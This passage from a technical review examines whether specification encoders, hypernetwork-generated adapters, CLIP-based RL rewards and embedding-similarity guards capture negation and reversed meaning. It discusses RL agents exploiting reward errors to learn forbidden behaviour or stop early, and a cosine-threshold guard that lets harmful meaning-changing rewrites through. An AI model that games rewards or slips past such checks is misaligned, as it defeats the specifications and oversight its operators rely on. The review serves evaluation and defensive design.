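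The encoder is Qwen3-8B itself. It processes the skill document followed by 16 learned tokens, and the software keeps the vectors of those tokens at all 36 layers. A hypernetwork with 537 million parameters turns them into two thin matrices for each layer. If a token's activation at some layer is h, the shifted activation is

h + α·U σ(D h)

where D and U are the two matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function and α sets the strength. Qwen3-8B never receives the document in its prompt.

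Li and Chen tested this on questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia in at most four steps. The table gives results for questions that need only one fact. Li and Chen ran the random shifts on a subset of 600 questions.

| What the software adds to the model | All 1,500 questions, % right | Subset of 600, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Shift from the correct skill document | 46.6 | 46.5 |
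| Shift from another document in the same domain | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| Shift from a document in a different domain | 47.9 | |
| Average of the shifts from nine skills | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Random shift of the same size (two tries) | | 37.3 and 40.2 |

The shift clearly matters, since a random one does nothing useful. But a document from another domain did better than the correct one by about 20 questions. Li and Chen ran a formal equivalence test only on the averaged shifts, which passed. For the wrong documents we have only the scores, which don't suggest that the correct document helps.

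The agent's behavior explains the gain. Without the shift, the agent wrote about 2,200 characters per step and often answered before searching. With it, the agent wrote 45 characters per step and searched first for 99.9 percent of questions. Li and Chen conclude that training taught the hypernetwork one generally useful habit, and that almost any skill document triggers it. They found the same pattern with LoRA adapters. An adapter built from the wrong skill also left accuracy unchanged.

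The more likely explanation is that the task doesn't require the document. When Li and Chen put the full, correct document in the prompt, accuracy on these questions rose only from 37.0 to 38.9 percent, so there is little to gain from conveying its instructions through a hypernetwork. A small encoder can't be the reason, because the encoder is an 8-billion-parameter language model and the software keeps 16 vectors per layer.

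The results on questions that need several facts are harder to explain this way. On these questions, the document in the prompt raised accuracy from 21.5 to 29.0 percent, so its contents were useful. Yet when the software removed the shift after the first search, the average of nine shifts did as well as the shift from the correct document, with 30.2 percent against 30.0. The useful part may have been advice that all nine documents share.

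Li and Chen's claim that the shift carries a habit, "not the content of the skill", is somewhat too strong. In the first training stage, on about 170,000 skill documents, the model had to reproduce each document from the shift alone, so the shift may contain much of the text that the question-answering test never used. Zhao and colleagues also begin by training their generator to reproduce skill documents. SKILL2STEER's results suggest that such training doesn't guarantee that the words will affect behavior, even if it preserves them.

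The wrong documents covered other topics, and none of them contradicted the right one. A stronger test would use a document on the same topic as the right one but with the opposite instruction, to answer without searching. If almost any skill document triggers the habit of searching first, the agent would still search first when given this one.

### A part that all adapters share

We can write the control signal for specification i as

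cᵢ = m + eᵢ

where m is the part common to all specifications and eᵢ is the part specific to one. Averaging nine signals gives m + (e₁ + … + e₉)/9, which keeps m intact and cuts each specific part to a ninth. Li and Chen's averaged shift lost no accuracy, so m must have done nearly all the work. The decomposition is only approximate for their system, because they averaged the matrices D and U rather than the shifts themselves.

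*Latent Merger* (2026) examined two other generators that turn documents into adapters, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, and found that each generator's adapters have a large part in common. Each generator's adapters for different documents pointed in more similar directions than adapters the researchers fine-tuned directly, and SHINE's were especially alike. The difference remained after the researchers scaled all adapters to the same size.

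A large m isn't a fault in itself. Every adapter for a customer-service model might need to make it polite and brief, and only eᵢ would have to differ between refund policies. But if m accounts for most of a benchmark score, the score is a poor measure of whether eᵢ is right, and eᵢ is the only part that a negation affects.

Even a visible difference in the control signal may have no effect on behavior. On the subset of 600 questions, Li and Chen added random noise to the trained shift, changing it by up to 207 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points. Getting different shifts from "search first" and "never search first" may therefore not mean that the model will behave differently. An adapter was far more sensitive to noise, losing 7 points at a level that barely changed the shift's accuracy.

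### Combining the request with the user's message

HyperSteer, the steering-vector generator of Sun and colleagues, uses a trained, shortened copy of the steered model as its encoder instead of a frozen embedding model. Sun and colleagues compared three versions that differ in what the encoder receives besides the written request.

An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on following the user's message, following the steering request and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The harmonic mean is low if any one rating is low. These are the scores on requests that were absent from training:

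| How the request reaches the model | Gemma-2-2b | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from the request alone | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| Steering vector from the request and message as one text | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| Steering vector from the request, with cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Request in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |

As the encoder processes the request, each of its layers uses cross-attention to draw on the activations that the user's message has produced in the larger model. The last token's vector then becomes the steering vector. The system still compresses the request into one vector, but it computes a new one for each message. For a policy with ten rules, the vector could in principle emphasize whichever rule the current message concerns. However, the hypernetwork must run for every message, whereas Text-to-LoRA needs to run only once per description.

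The encoder needs little grasp of grammar to do well on this test. The requests come from labels for concepts in a language model's activations, so an answer typically succeeds by including the requested concept. In a small follow-up test, a version with cross-attention that started from random weights scored 0.58 on new requests, compared with 0.62 for one that started from a pretrained language model. The randomly initialized version could still use the larger model's activations, but the small difference suggests that linking concept words to directions is enough for most of the score. A request to avoid C++ is different because its main concept word points towards C++.

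### Passing a written restatement along with the adapter

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) gives the controlled model some text as well as an adapter. Two 4-billion-parameter language models process the specification, and the model they control has only 0.6 billion parameters, whereas the controlled model is usually the larger one.

Take the specification "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." The first 4B model, which the researchers use without further training, restates the task clearly and adds a few examples of inputs and outputs. The second, which they do train, processes both the specification and the restatement, followed by 64 learned tokens. The system averages the vectors of these tokens into one, and a small network turns the average into coefficients a₁ to a₆₄ and b₁ to b₆₄ for each weight matrix. The adapter is then

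A = Σ aₙAₙ and B = Σ bₙBₙ

where the matrices Aₙ and Bₙ are the same for all specifications. The 0.6B model runs with this adapter and receives the restatement in its prompt before each email.

The researchers trained and tested the system on FuzzyBench, a dataset of 10 million examples in which each specification defines a small text-processing function. The system had not seen the test specifications during training. FuzzyBench is a much better test than a set of school science questions because the input alone seldom determines the right output. The same email could require the output "urgent" under one specification and a reformatted date under another.

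The gain from a generated adapter over one fixed adapter is correspondingly larger than in the other systems:

| System and test | No adapter or shift, % | One for all specifications, % | Generated from the right specification, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA, ten benchmarks | 55.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| SKILL2STEER, one-fact questions | 38.5 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
| Program-as-Weights, FuzzyBench | 9.8 | 52.1 | 73.8 |

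The adapter probably contributes most of the 21.7-point gain on FuzzyBench, though the restatement may account for a little of it. In a separate comparison, giving the 0.6B model the original specification instead of the restatement lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Of the generators with published scores, this one has the best evidence that an adapter can carry the details of a specification.

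Zhang and colleagues' system generates an adapter from a single averaged vector. When they kept a separate vector for each of the 64 tokens, accuracy fell from 62.2 to 56.0 percent. They have no clear explanation. One possibility is that averaging discards less here than in an ordinary embedding model, because training adjusts the 4B model so that the average contains what the adapter needs. Using more vectors may therefore not fix a generator, even if a single vector limits embedding models built for search.

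An adapter may also add nothing when the prompt already describes the task. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model documentation and examples for software tools, along with an adapter generated by a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork's text encoder was MiniLM, a small model that produces 384 numbers per text. Across four benchmarks, the examples raised the success rate by 21.5 points and the documentation raised it by 5.0, while the adapter added nothing. Kumar concludes that the examples and documentation already specified the tasks completely. Developers who combine a prompt with an adapter should therefore test the adapter separately, since a good overall result may come entirely from the prompt.

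### Rewording is only half of the test

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well Program-as-Weights tolerates imperfect specifications. They changed the test specifications in seven ways and left the inputs alone.

| Change to the specification | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9 |
| Typos | 66.2 |
| Grammar errors | 67.3 |
| Ambiguous wording | 65.1 |
| Altered formatting | 65.3 |
| Terse wording | 65.0 |
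| Paraphrase | 66.1 |
| Several kinds of noise combined | 63.3 |

The restatement provides some of this robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the system to compare the two inputs. Heavy typos lowered accuracy to 61.1 percent when the 0.6B model received the restatement and to 56.6 percent when it received the original specification. The first 4B model evidently corrects many of the errors before the text reaches the smaller one.

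These results are useful for judging whether a reworded policy will change a model's behavior, but they don't show whether the behavior will change when the policy's meaning does. A generator whose output didn't depend on its specification would be perfectly robust to paraphrase. Program-as-Weights clearly does use its specification, but none of the seven changes adds or removes a "not" or swaps two roles.

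As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a weight or steering-vector generator on specifications that differ only in a negation or a role swap. The gap is surprising because researchers have released many generators this year and the test would be simple.

The closest existing test may be one in *vSFT*, which checks whether a model's output follows a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields the data must have and the type of each. A hypernetwork trained on household tasks in a text-based game generated adapters for the model. With these adapters, the model followed the schemas better than it did with ordinary prompting, and the advantage was largest for the most complex schemas. A general tendency to write tidy JSON would help with the syntax, but matching a particular schema requires its details. So adapters can apparently convey precise requirements, at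 least when these consist of names and types, but it is still unknown whether they can convey which requirements a clause reverses.

### Why a good benchmark score doesn't settle it

A generator can do well on most of these benchmarks with very little information from the specification. Picking one of 479 training tasks takes about 9 bits (log₂ 479), and picking one of the six datasets in the Drag-and-Drop experiment takes 2.6. A "not" adds one more bit, but using it reduces the training loss only if some specification appears both with and without the "not" and the two versions call for different outputs. Descriptions of benchmark tasks hardly ever come in such pairs, such as "Solve these math problems" and "Do not solve these math problems".

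Training may make a generator insensitive to negation. With gte-large-en-v1.5, Cao's headline about polar bear DNA was at a distance of 0.53 from its paraphrase but only 0.32 from its negation. A good hypernetwork should produce nearly the same adapter for two paraphrases, so it learns to keep the adapter nearly the same when the embedding moves by about 0.53. If it does this for movements in every direction, negating the description will also barely change the adapter. To avoid this, it has to learn from examples of negation which direction matters. This is only one headline, and task descriptions may behave differently, but Text-to-LoRA uses the same encoder.

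I therefore expect Text-to-LoRA to produce similar adapters for "Answer with a single word" and "Do not answer with a single word". Program-as-Weights is more likely to distinguish them, because its encoder is a trained language model and the model it controls also receives the rule as text. But recent language models often give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains "not", and the model that applies the rule in Program-as-Weights has only 0.6 billion parameters.

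## Encoded instructions as rewards and as robot commands

An embedded instruction can also control a model while it learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions and gradually favors the ones that earn more reward. If the reward comes from comparing the agent's behavior with an embedded instruction, an error in how the encoder handles "not" affects what the agent learns.

### CLIP similarity as a reward

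Before training starts, CLIP's text encoder embeds the task sentence once. During training, CLIP's image encoder embeds each video frame of the agent. The reward for frame v under instruction l is the cosine of the two embeddings:

R(v) = cos(text(l), image(v))

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot from sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time on five of eight tasks: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of episodes and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

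The robot learned to kneel only when the largest of four CLIP models supplied the rewards. The success rate was 100 percent with that model and zero with the others, although the rewards' agreement with human labels improved steadily with model size. Even with the largest model, the success rate was only 36 percent when the simulator had its original colors and camera angle.

The researchers also tried goal-baseline regularization, which uses a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", alongside the one describing the task. It moves each image embedding partway towards the line through the two sentences' embeddings, which removes some details unrelated to the task. For kneeling, this brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models, but it didn't help with the three tasks that had gone badly.

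All eight task sentences described what the robot should do, and none contained a negation.

### A worked example with "not kneeling"

Suppose someone wants the robot to do anything except kneel and writes "a robot that is not kneeling". The cosines in this table are made up, but they follow the usual pattern for CLIP, whose training captions rarely mention what is absent.

| Frame | "a robot kneeling" | "a robot that is not kneeling" |
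|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Robot standing | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Adding "not" cuts kneeling's lead over standing from 0.08 to 0.05, but kneeling still earns the higher reward, so the robot learns the forbidden pose. The effect of "not" would need to be nearly three times as large for standing to earn more.

Training turns this small lead into a firm habit. Rocamonde and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps and a discount of 0.95, which means that each step's reward counts 5 percent less than the one before. A constant reward r then adds up to

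r(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹⁹) = 19.9r

so a robot that always kneels earns 5.96 and one that always stands earns 4.97. Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, favors options roughly in proportion to exp(return/T), where the temperature T sets how much the agent explores. With a made-up T of 0.1, a lead of 0.05 on a single frame favors kneeling by only 1.6 to 1. The lead of 0.99 over a whole episode favors it by about 20,000 to 1.

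Training also pushes the agent toward encoder errors that raise its reward. Over 10 million training steps, the agent has many chances to find poses that the encoder scores too highly, including poses too rare to appear in a test set.

A larger CLIP model could make the robot more likely to kneel when the instruction says not to. With the three smaller models, the robot failed to learn kneeling even from the affirmative sentence, so it probably wouldn't learn it from the negated one. The robot can learn kneeling with the largest model, but size doesn't seem to improve CLIP's handling of negation. Goal-baseline regularization could also end up rewarding kneeling, because the main difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot that is not kneeling" may well be the mention of kneeling.

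Comparing the instruction with its opposite works better in this example. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) use a softmax to turn the scores of several goals into shares that add up to 1, and reward the agent only if its goal's share exceeds a threshold. With the two sentences in the table as the goals and a temperature of 0.01, "not kneeling" gets a share of 0.12 for the kneeling frame and 0.73 for the standing frame, so a threshold of 0.5 rewards only standing. However, Baumli and colleagues drew the competing goals from the agent's list of tasks, which might not include the opposite sentence.

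Developers can also leave out the "not" and penalize similarity to the unwanted behavior. In the example, a penalty for resembling "a robot kneeling" gives kneeling −0.32 and standing −0.24, so standing gets the higher reward. LORD, a method for self-driving cars, uses only descriptions of what to avoid, such as "two cars have collided". *VLM-RL* (2024) adds a description of what should happen, because descriptions of what to avoid give the agent little guidance about what to do.

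### Tests on negated and compound instructions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of video games paired with instructions, then tested it on matching pairs they had altered. The similarity between instruction and recording stayed high when they added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two steps, or left a step out. The fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as hard negatives, so training on these alone wasn't enough to fix the problem.

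Rewards for incomplete work give an agent a reason to stop early. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues saw agents collect rewards for the easiest actions, such as moving in some direction, instead of finishing the task.

They then trained agents with several kinds of reward. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
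|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Plus a bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Plus CLIP similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Plus CLIP similarity, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Plus a stricter CLIP reward (latest frame) and the novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Ordinary CLIP rewards made the agents worse in every game, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, about 98 percent of the pairs that CLIP approved in a held-out test were correct, so a good score on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee a good reward. Some of the damage had causes other than the encoder. Crafter's fixed instructions gave no guidance for events such as a zombie attack, and CLIP struggled with Minigrid's abstract graphics.

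In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues started with a perfect reward and either removed some of the correct rewards or added small undeserved ones. The undeserved rewards did more harm. They draw the agent to the wrong place, where it may find more of them, whereas missing rewards slow learning. Misunderstanding a "not" causes both errors, since the agent is rewarded for the forbidden behavior and not for the permitted one.

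Their stricter reward is given only once, when the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and is smaller for instructions that trigger it often. This stops undeserved rewards from accumulating, but it can't correct a reversed ranking. In the kneeling example, any threshold low enough to reward standing also rewards kneeling.

Errors in CLIP rewards don't always grow during training. Baumli and colleagues found that true performance rose along with the CLIP reward throughout training. Their tasks included finding and lifting objects and opening phone apps, where success depends mostly on matching the right object or app.

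Researchers still use similarity rewards. *MARVL* (2026) describes the CLIP score as a common choice, and *MVR* (2026) uses a similar model trained on video and text. A newer approach gives the instruction and a video of the robot to a vision-language model, which outputs a score. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that scored short robot tasks better than much larger general models. When used to train a real robot, rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model worked better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as those from people. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses vision-language models to generate rewards while a robot learns. These models can process a "not" in the instruction together with the video, which should help, but vision-language models also lose accuracy on negated questions.

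### From the command to the robot's movements

A robot policy takes a command as input and outputs movements. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier policies such as RT-1 and Octo typically used a separate, pretrained text encoder. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) fed the same embedding from a frozen DistilBERT encoder to both the policy and the reward that trained it, so a "not" missing from that embedding would be missing from both. The paper found such rewards too noisy for learning a final task and used them only in a first stage of training. *CLIP-RL* (Gautam and Diddigi, 2025) warns against starting a new policy from old ones with similar instruction embeddings, because similar wording doesn't always call for similar actions.

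Most newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a large model that processes images and text together. Fang and colleagues tested several by adding negated mentions of irrelevant objects to commands, without changing the correct action. The success rate of a fine-tuned π0 model fell from 46.5 to 22.2 percent. Training on paraphrased commands barely reduced the drop. Unfamiliar wording may explain some of the drop, since the negation also changed the form of the command.

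Octo was the most relevant policy in the test because it has a separate text encoder. But it completed at most 8.3 percent of the original tasks, too few to show how a "not" in the instruction affects its behavior.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested commands that forbid a whole task, using five phrasings such as "do not" and "never". The model, OpenVLA, carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts. In 92 matched cases, negation lowered the rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 14-point fall to a 3-point rise, so it may have had no effect. This version of OpenVLA was fine-tuned on ten commands, none of them negated, so nothing in the fine-tuning taught it that a command can mean "stay still".

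### NegaBench

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) presents NegaBench, the most thorough test of negated robot commands. NegaBench has ten simulated scenarios, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. The robot succeeds only if it completes the task and violates none of the exclusions. The benchmark tests each command in 100 episodes, all in scenes where a scripted controller has already completed the task.

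The table shows success rates for π0.5, a newer relative of π0, with four ways of handling negation.

| Kind of exclusion and example | Affirmative training only, % | Negated demonstrations added, % | Command rewritten, % | NegaAlign, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: "place any food except the chips on the plate" | 3.50 | 77.75 | 52.00 | 77.50 |
| Attribute: "pick up the drink that is not red" | 0.50 | 93.00 | 94.00 | 94.50 |
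| Comparison: "pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 7.00 | 81.00 | 25.50 | 78.00 |
| Goal location: "pick up the tomato but don't place it into the box" | 0.00 | 92.50 | 60.50 | 93.50 |
| Several at once: "pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 2.00 | 98.75 | 46.50 | 98.75 |
| Average, negated commands | 2.60 | 88.60 | 55.70 | 88.45 |
| Average, affirmative commands | 92.77 | 91.41 | 71.58 | 92.51 |

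After training only on affirmative commands, π0.5 succeeded on 92.77 percent of affirmative commands, so it had the necessary skills. A robot that chose objects at random would often satisfy a negated command by luck, so π0.5's 2.60 percent success rate on negated commands suggests that it usually chooses the object the command rules out. CLIP's 3 percent on negative captions probably has the same cause.

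NegaAlign, Li and colleagues' own method, leaves the policy unchanged and inserts small trained layers at eight points in its vision-language model. These have 11.6 million parameters in total. Each layer summarizes the command in 224 numbers for its content and 32 for its polarity, meaning whether it is negated. The polarity numbers set a gate g between 0 and 1, and the vector h for each token of the command becomes

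h + gΔ

where Δ moves the vector towards an affirmative command that satisfies the negated one. For "pick up the drink that is not red", this is "pick up the drink that is green". Training pushes g towards 0 for affirmative commands so that the layer leaves them alone.

A second part of the training makes the model's image vectors match those the original policy computes for the affirmative command. Without this part, success on negated commands was only 21.35 percent. With an ungated layer instead, success on negated commands was 86.65 percent, but success on affirmative commands fell to 40.52 percent.

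π0.5 uses the text mainly to change how its image vectors represent the scene. When the researchers blocked the image vectors from receiving information from the text, the robot's actions hardly differed between allowed and excluded commands. Blocking the action generator's direct access to the text had little effect in the deeper layers. A policy can therefore represent a "not" correctly in its text and still act on the wrong object.

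Adding negated demonstrations worked equally well for π0.5 but required 800 recorded episodes and about 180 hours of training on 467 million parameters. NegaAlign needed no negated demonstrations and took 4.6 hours. For two other policies, π0 and GR00T, NegaAlign reached 63.30 and 57.75 percent on negated commands, while joint training on negated demonstrations reached 71.25 and 68.85 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested NegaAlign on a real robot arm with five household commands. Success on the negated versions rose from 31 to 222 of 250 trials (12.4 to 88.8 percent), while success on affirmative commands barely changed. On "Put a bowl into the microwave, except the stainless-steel bowl", the robot went from 0 to 48 successes in 50 trials. It could still put the steel bowl in when told to, so it hadn't just learned to avoid that bowl.

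These results don't show that NegaAlign handles negation in general, because it was tested only on commands it had trained on. Its training used 13 negated commands, each paired by hand with one or two affirmative equivalents. The simulated test used the same 13, and the five real-world commands had also been used in training. A lookup table could replace each command with its affirmative equivalent without any grasp of negation, and the original π0.5 would then probably succeed about 93 percent of the time. Joint training used the same negated commands, so its score has the same limitation.

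The rewriting test is harder because the rewriting model had no such training. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, received the camera image and rewrote each command as an affirmative one for π0.5. It handled attributes well, such as turning "not red" into "green". But it turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate", and it returned the dumbbell command in the table unchanged. It also rewrote commands that were already affirmative, which probably explains why success on those fell by 21 points. Li and colleagues conclude that direct rewriting isn't effective in this setting. That is fair for one 2-billion-parameter model without task-specific training, but a stronger model that rewrites only negated commands might do much better.

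NegaBench shows that negation errors can reach a robot's actions, but it doesn't show that the text encoder causes them. The policies it tests process commands with a vision-language model, and the errors could come from that model or from the robot training that follows. Fang and colleagues found that PaliGemma, the model underlying π0, understood their varied commands considerably better before robot training. However, APT, a policy designed to preserve its original language abilities, scored only 8.20 percent on NegaBench's negated commands. A likely cause is therefore the lack of negated commands in robot training, which would also affect a policy whose separate encoder represented "not" perfectly.

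## Testing an encoder with matched pairs of specifications

When a robot picks up a drink it was told not to pick up, the encoder may have failed to represent the "not", or the policy may never have learned to use it. Testing the encoder separately helps distinguish these two causes. The test requires a few hundred short texts and no training of the larger model.

The obvious test, which checks whether the encoder places a rule closer to a paraphrase than to its reversal, is misleading. The reversal usually shares far more of the rule's words, so an encoder that responds strongly to wording will fail the test even if it also represents the meaning well.

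### Separating meaning from wording

The solution is to vary meaning and wording independently. For example, a tester can write four variants of "Refuse refund requests made after 30 days" and compare each with this original, called the anchor. The numbers are each variant's lexical overlap with the anchor.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Decline refund requests made after 30 days" (0.75) | "Customers who wait over thirty days to ask get no money back" (0.06) |
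| Opposite meaning | "Approve refund requests made after 30 days" (0.75) | "Customers who wait over thirty days to ask get their money back" (0.06) |

The anchor and the "approve" version share six of their eight distinct tokens, so their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75. Changing "refuse" to "decline" also gives 0.75. The distant variants share only "days" with the anchor, so their overlap is 1/18, or about 0.06. A fair test compares the two cells in the same column because they overlap equally with the anchor. The obvious test compares the distant paraphrase with the close reversal, which differ in overlap as well as meaning.

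Frias built a set like this for 20 anchors, 80 pairs in all. Half the anchors tested whether two hypotheses were the same, and half tested whether a rewrite kept a constraint. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with their anchors and full restatements about 0.06. Nine encoder configurations on two tasks gave 18 results for each comparison:

| What the cosine has to tell apart | AUROC |
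|---|---|
| Distant restatements from close reversals (the obvious test) | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same meaning from opposite meaning, at equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Close wording from distant wording, at equal meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

In the obvious test, 13 of the 18 results were exactly 0.000, meaning every reversal scored higher than every restatement. When the overlap was equal, the same encoders ranged from slightly below chance to fairly good. The two best, BGE and mxbai, scored 0.79 to 0.90 on complete reversals and paraphrases that both overlapped the anchor by about 0.72. So cosine similarity does reflect reversals in some encoders, but it reflects wording far more reliably. The near-perfect scores in the last row depend on the large gap between close and distant wording. They fell to between 0.62 and 0.93 when Frias compared texts with more similar overlaps.

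Frias briefly based two headline claims on the obvious comparison, in which a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 cases. Both claims were removed during a review of the paper. At equal overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Some of the evidence on negation has the same weakness. Cao's headline about polar bear DNA has an overlap of 0.88 with its negated version but only 0.50 with its paraphrase. The error rate of about one in four on Cao's simple test therefore probably overstates how poorly those encoders represent negation. It is still a reason to be cautious about cosine similarity, because real rewrites also change more of the wording than real reversals do.

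### What fixed thresholds let through

The production guard that Frias audited is meant to catch rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It raises an alarm if the cosine between the instruction and the rewrite falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them, since the lowest cosine was 0.832. The change from "withhold" to "administer" the study drug, one of the 56, had a cosine of 0.9608.

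A stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed the guard, because the 15 faithful rewrites had cosines of 0.869 to 0.993, almost the same range as the harmful edits. No threshold gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose the threshold using the test answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful rewrites approved and the share of harmful edits blocked, so a guard that approves everything gets 0.5.

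The guard did worst on edits that many negation tests leave out. The table shows how well its score separated each kind of edit from faithful rewrites:

| Edit | First set, AUROC | Separately written set, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

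These figures come from only five faithful rewrites in the first set and ten in the second. They also mix the effects of meaning and wording, since changing "must" to "should" alters a single word. They therefore don't prove that encoders represent obligations worse than negation. The cause hardly matters to someone running the guard, because a policy that has become optional will pass either way.

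Popular toolkits for language-model applications use the same kind of check. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* by default accepts an answer if its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8. In the documentation's example, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against "The sky is blue" and passes, and the same page includes a warning that a high score doesn't always mean a correct answer. LangChain's redundancy filter drops a document at a cosine of 0.95. When Frias ran both at their defaults, the answer check accepted 42.5 to 85 percent of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and the filter dropped the disagreeing document 20 to 90 percent of the time. None of the four toolkit test suites Frias examined included a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions.

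Frias also tried five thresholds used in practice, from 0.30 to 0.95, with every encoder and both tasks. Balanced accuracy had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700. The best threshold for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56, and a gate has no advance information about which kind of rewrite it will get.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the encoder. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, studied semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one. Random pairs of questions had an average cosine of about 0 with the encoder MiniLM and 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base. A threshold of 0.55 was about the typical cosine between a question and its nearest neighbor with MiniLM, but with gte-base essentially every question counted as a match. The drift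 guard's threshold of 0.60 would have much the same effect with gte-base. Even with MiniLM, 0.55 was far too loose. In two of the three datasets, a language model judged that only 2.1 to 3.9 percent of the sampled matches could share an answer.

Adjusting the threshold to the encoder solves only part of the problem. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier system, vCache, whose developers found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily.

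### Three repairs that didn't transfer

Frias tried an encoder that had done well in the matched test, then a rule that combined cosine similarity with lexical overlap. Frias then replaced the encoder with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts together and predicts whether one follows from the other. Chance is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
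|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai and keep the gate | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the combined rule would pass. It worked on the first set because faithful rewrites there had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50, while harmful edits averaged about 0.65, so high overlap helped identify harmful edits. In the second set, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.06 to 0.79, and high overlap was no longer useful for this. A developer who tested only on the first set would have shipped a gate that performed close to chance on another writer's text.

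The matched test has only ten pairs per cell for each task. One model generated the pairs, all as short software and clinical instructions in a single style, and one annotator labeled them. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The "separate author" of the second set was a new AI session with no access to the first set or the code, rather than an independent person. The case against the obvious test is much stronger than any ranking of encoders from these data, because the near-zero scores appeared with every encoder.

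### Building a matched test

Someone choosing an encoder for written specifications can adapt Frias's design as follows:

1. Write down the pass mark before computing any embeddings.
2. List the edits that would reverse or weaken your own specifications, and pick anchors from rules you really use.
3. Write the four variants of each anchor without looking at any encoder's scores.
4. Compute the overlaps, and rewrite variants until same-meaning and opposite-meaning texts match at each level.
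5. Have a second author, who hasn't seen the first set, write another one.
6. Score close and distant wording separately, for every kind of edit.

The overlap check is easy to skip, but a set of pairs can easily fail it. In Frias's first handwritten set, the two average overlaps that should have matched were 0.721 and 0.520.

The matched pairs should include edits other than adding or removing "not". *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters by comparing a translated sentence with the English original and with an altered English version. The translation shares few words with either, so an encoder gains little from matching words. Negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect, while swapped roles, antonyms and broader terms, such as "bird" for "penguin", were all harder.

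Legal texts point the same way. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as changing *doit* (must) to *peut* (may), and measured how much of a metric's range each edit used. For an original s, an edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u, the margin is

[m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

The encoder LaBSE scored 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.972 for edited ones and 0.292 for unrelated ones. Its margin is the drop in score for edited sentences divided by the drop for unrelated ones, which is 0.028/0.708, or about 0.04. All seven embedding-based metrics had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, below the 0.079 for lexical overlap. Averaged over all 13 scoring methods, some of which weren't encoders, the margin was 0.333 for deleting a negation, 0.241 for changing "must" to "may", 0.069 for exchanging "and" with "or", and 0.035 for exchanging insurer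 with insured.

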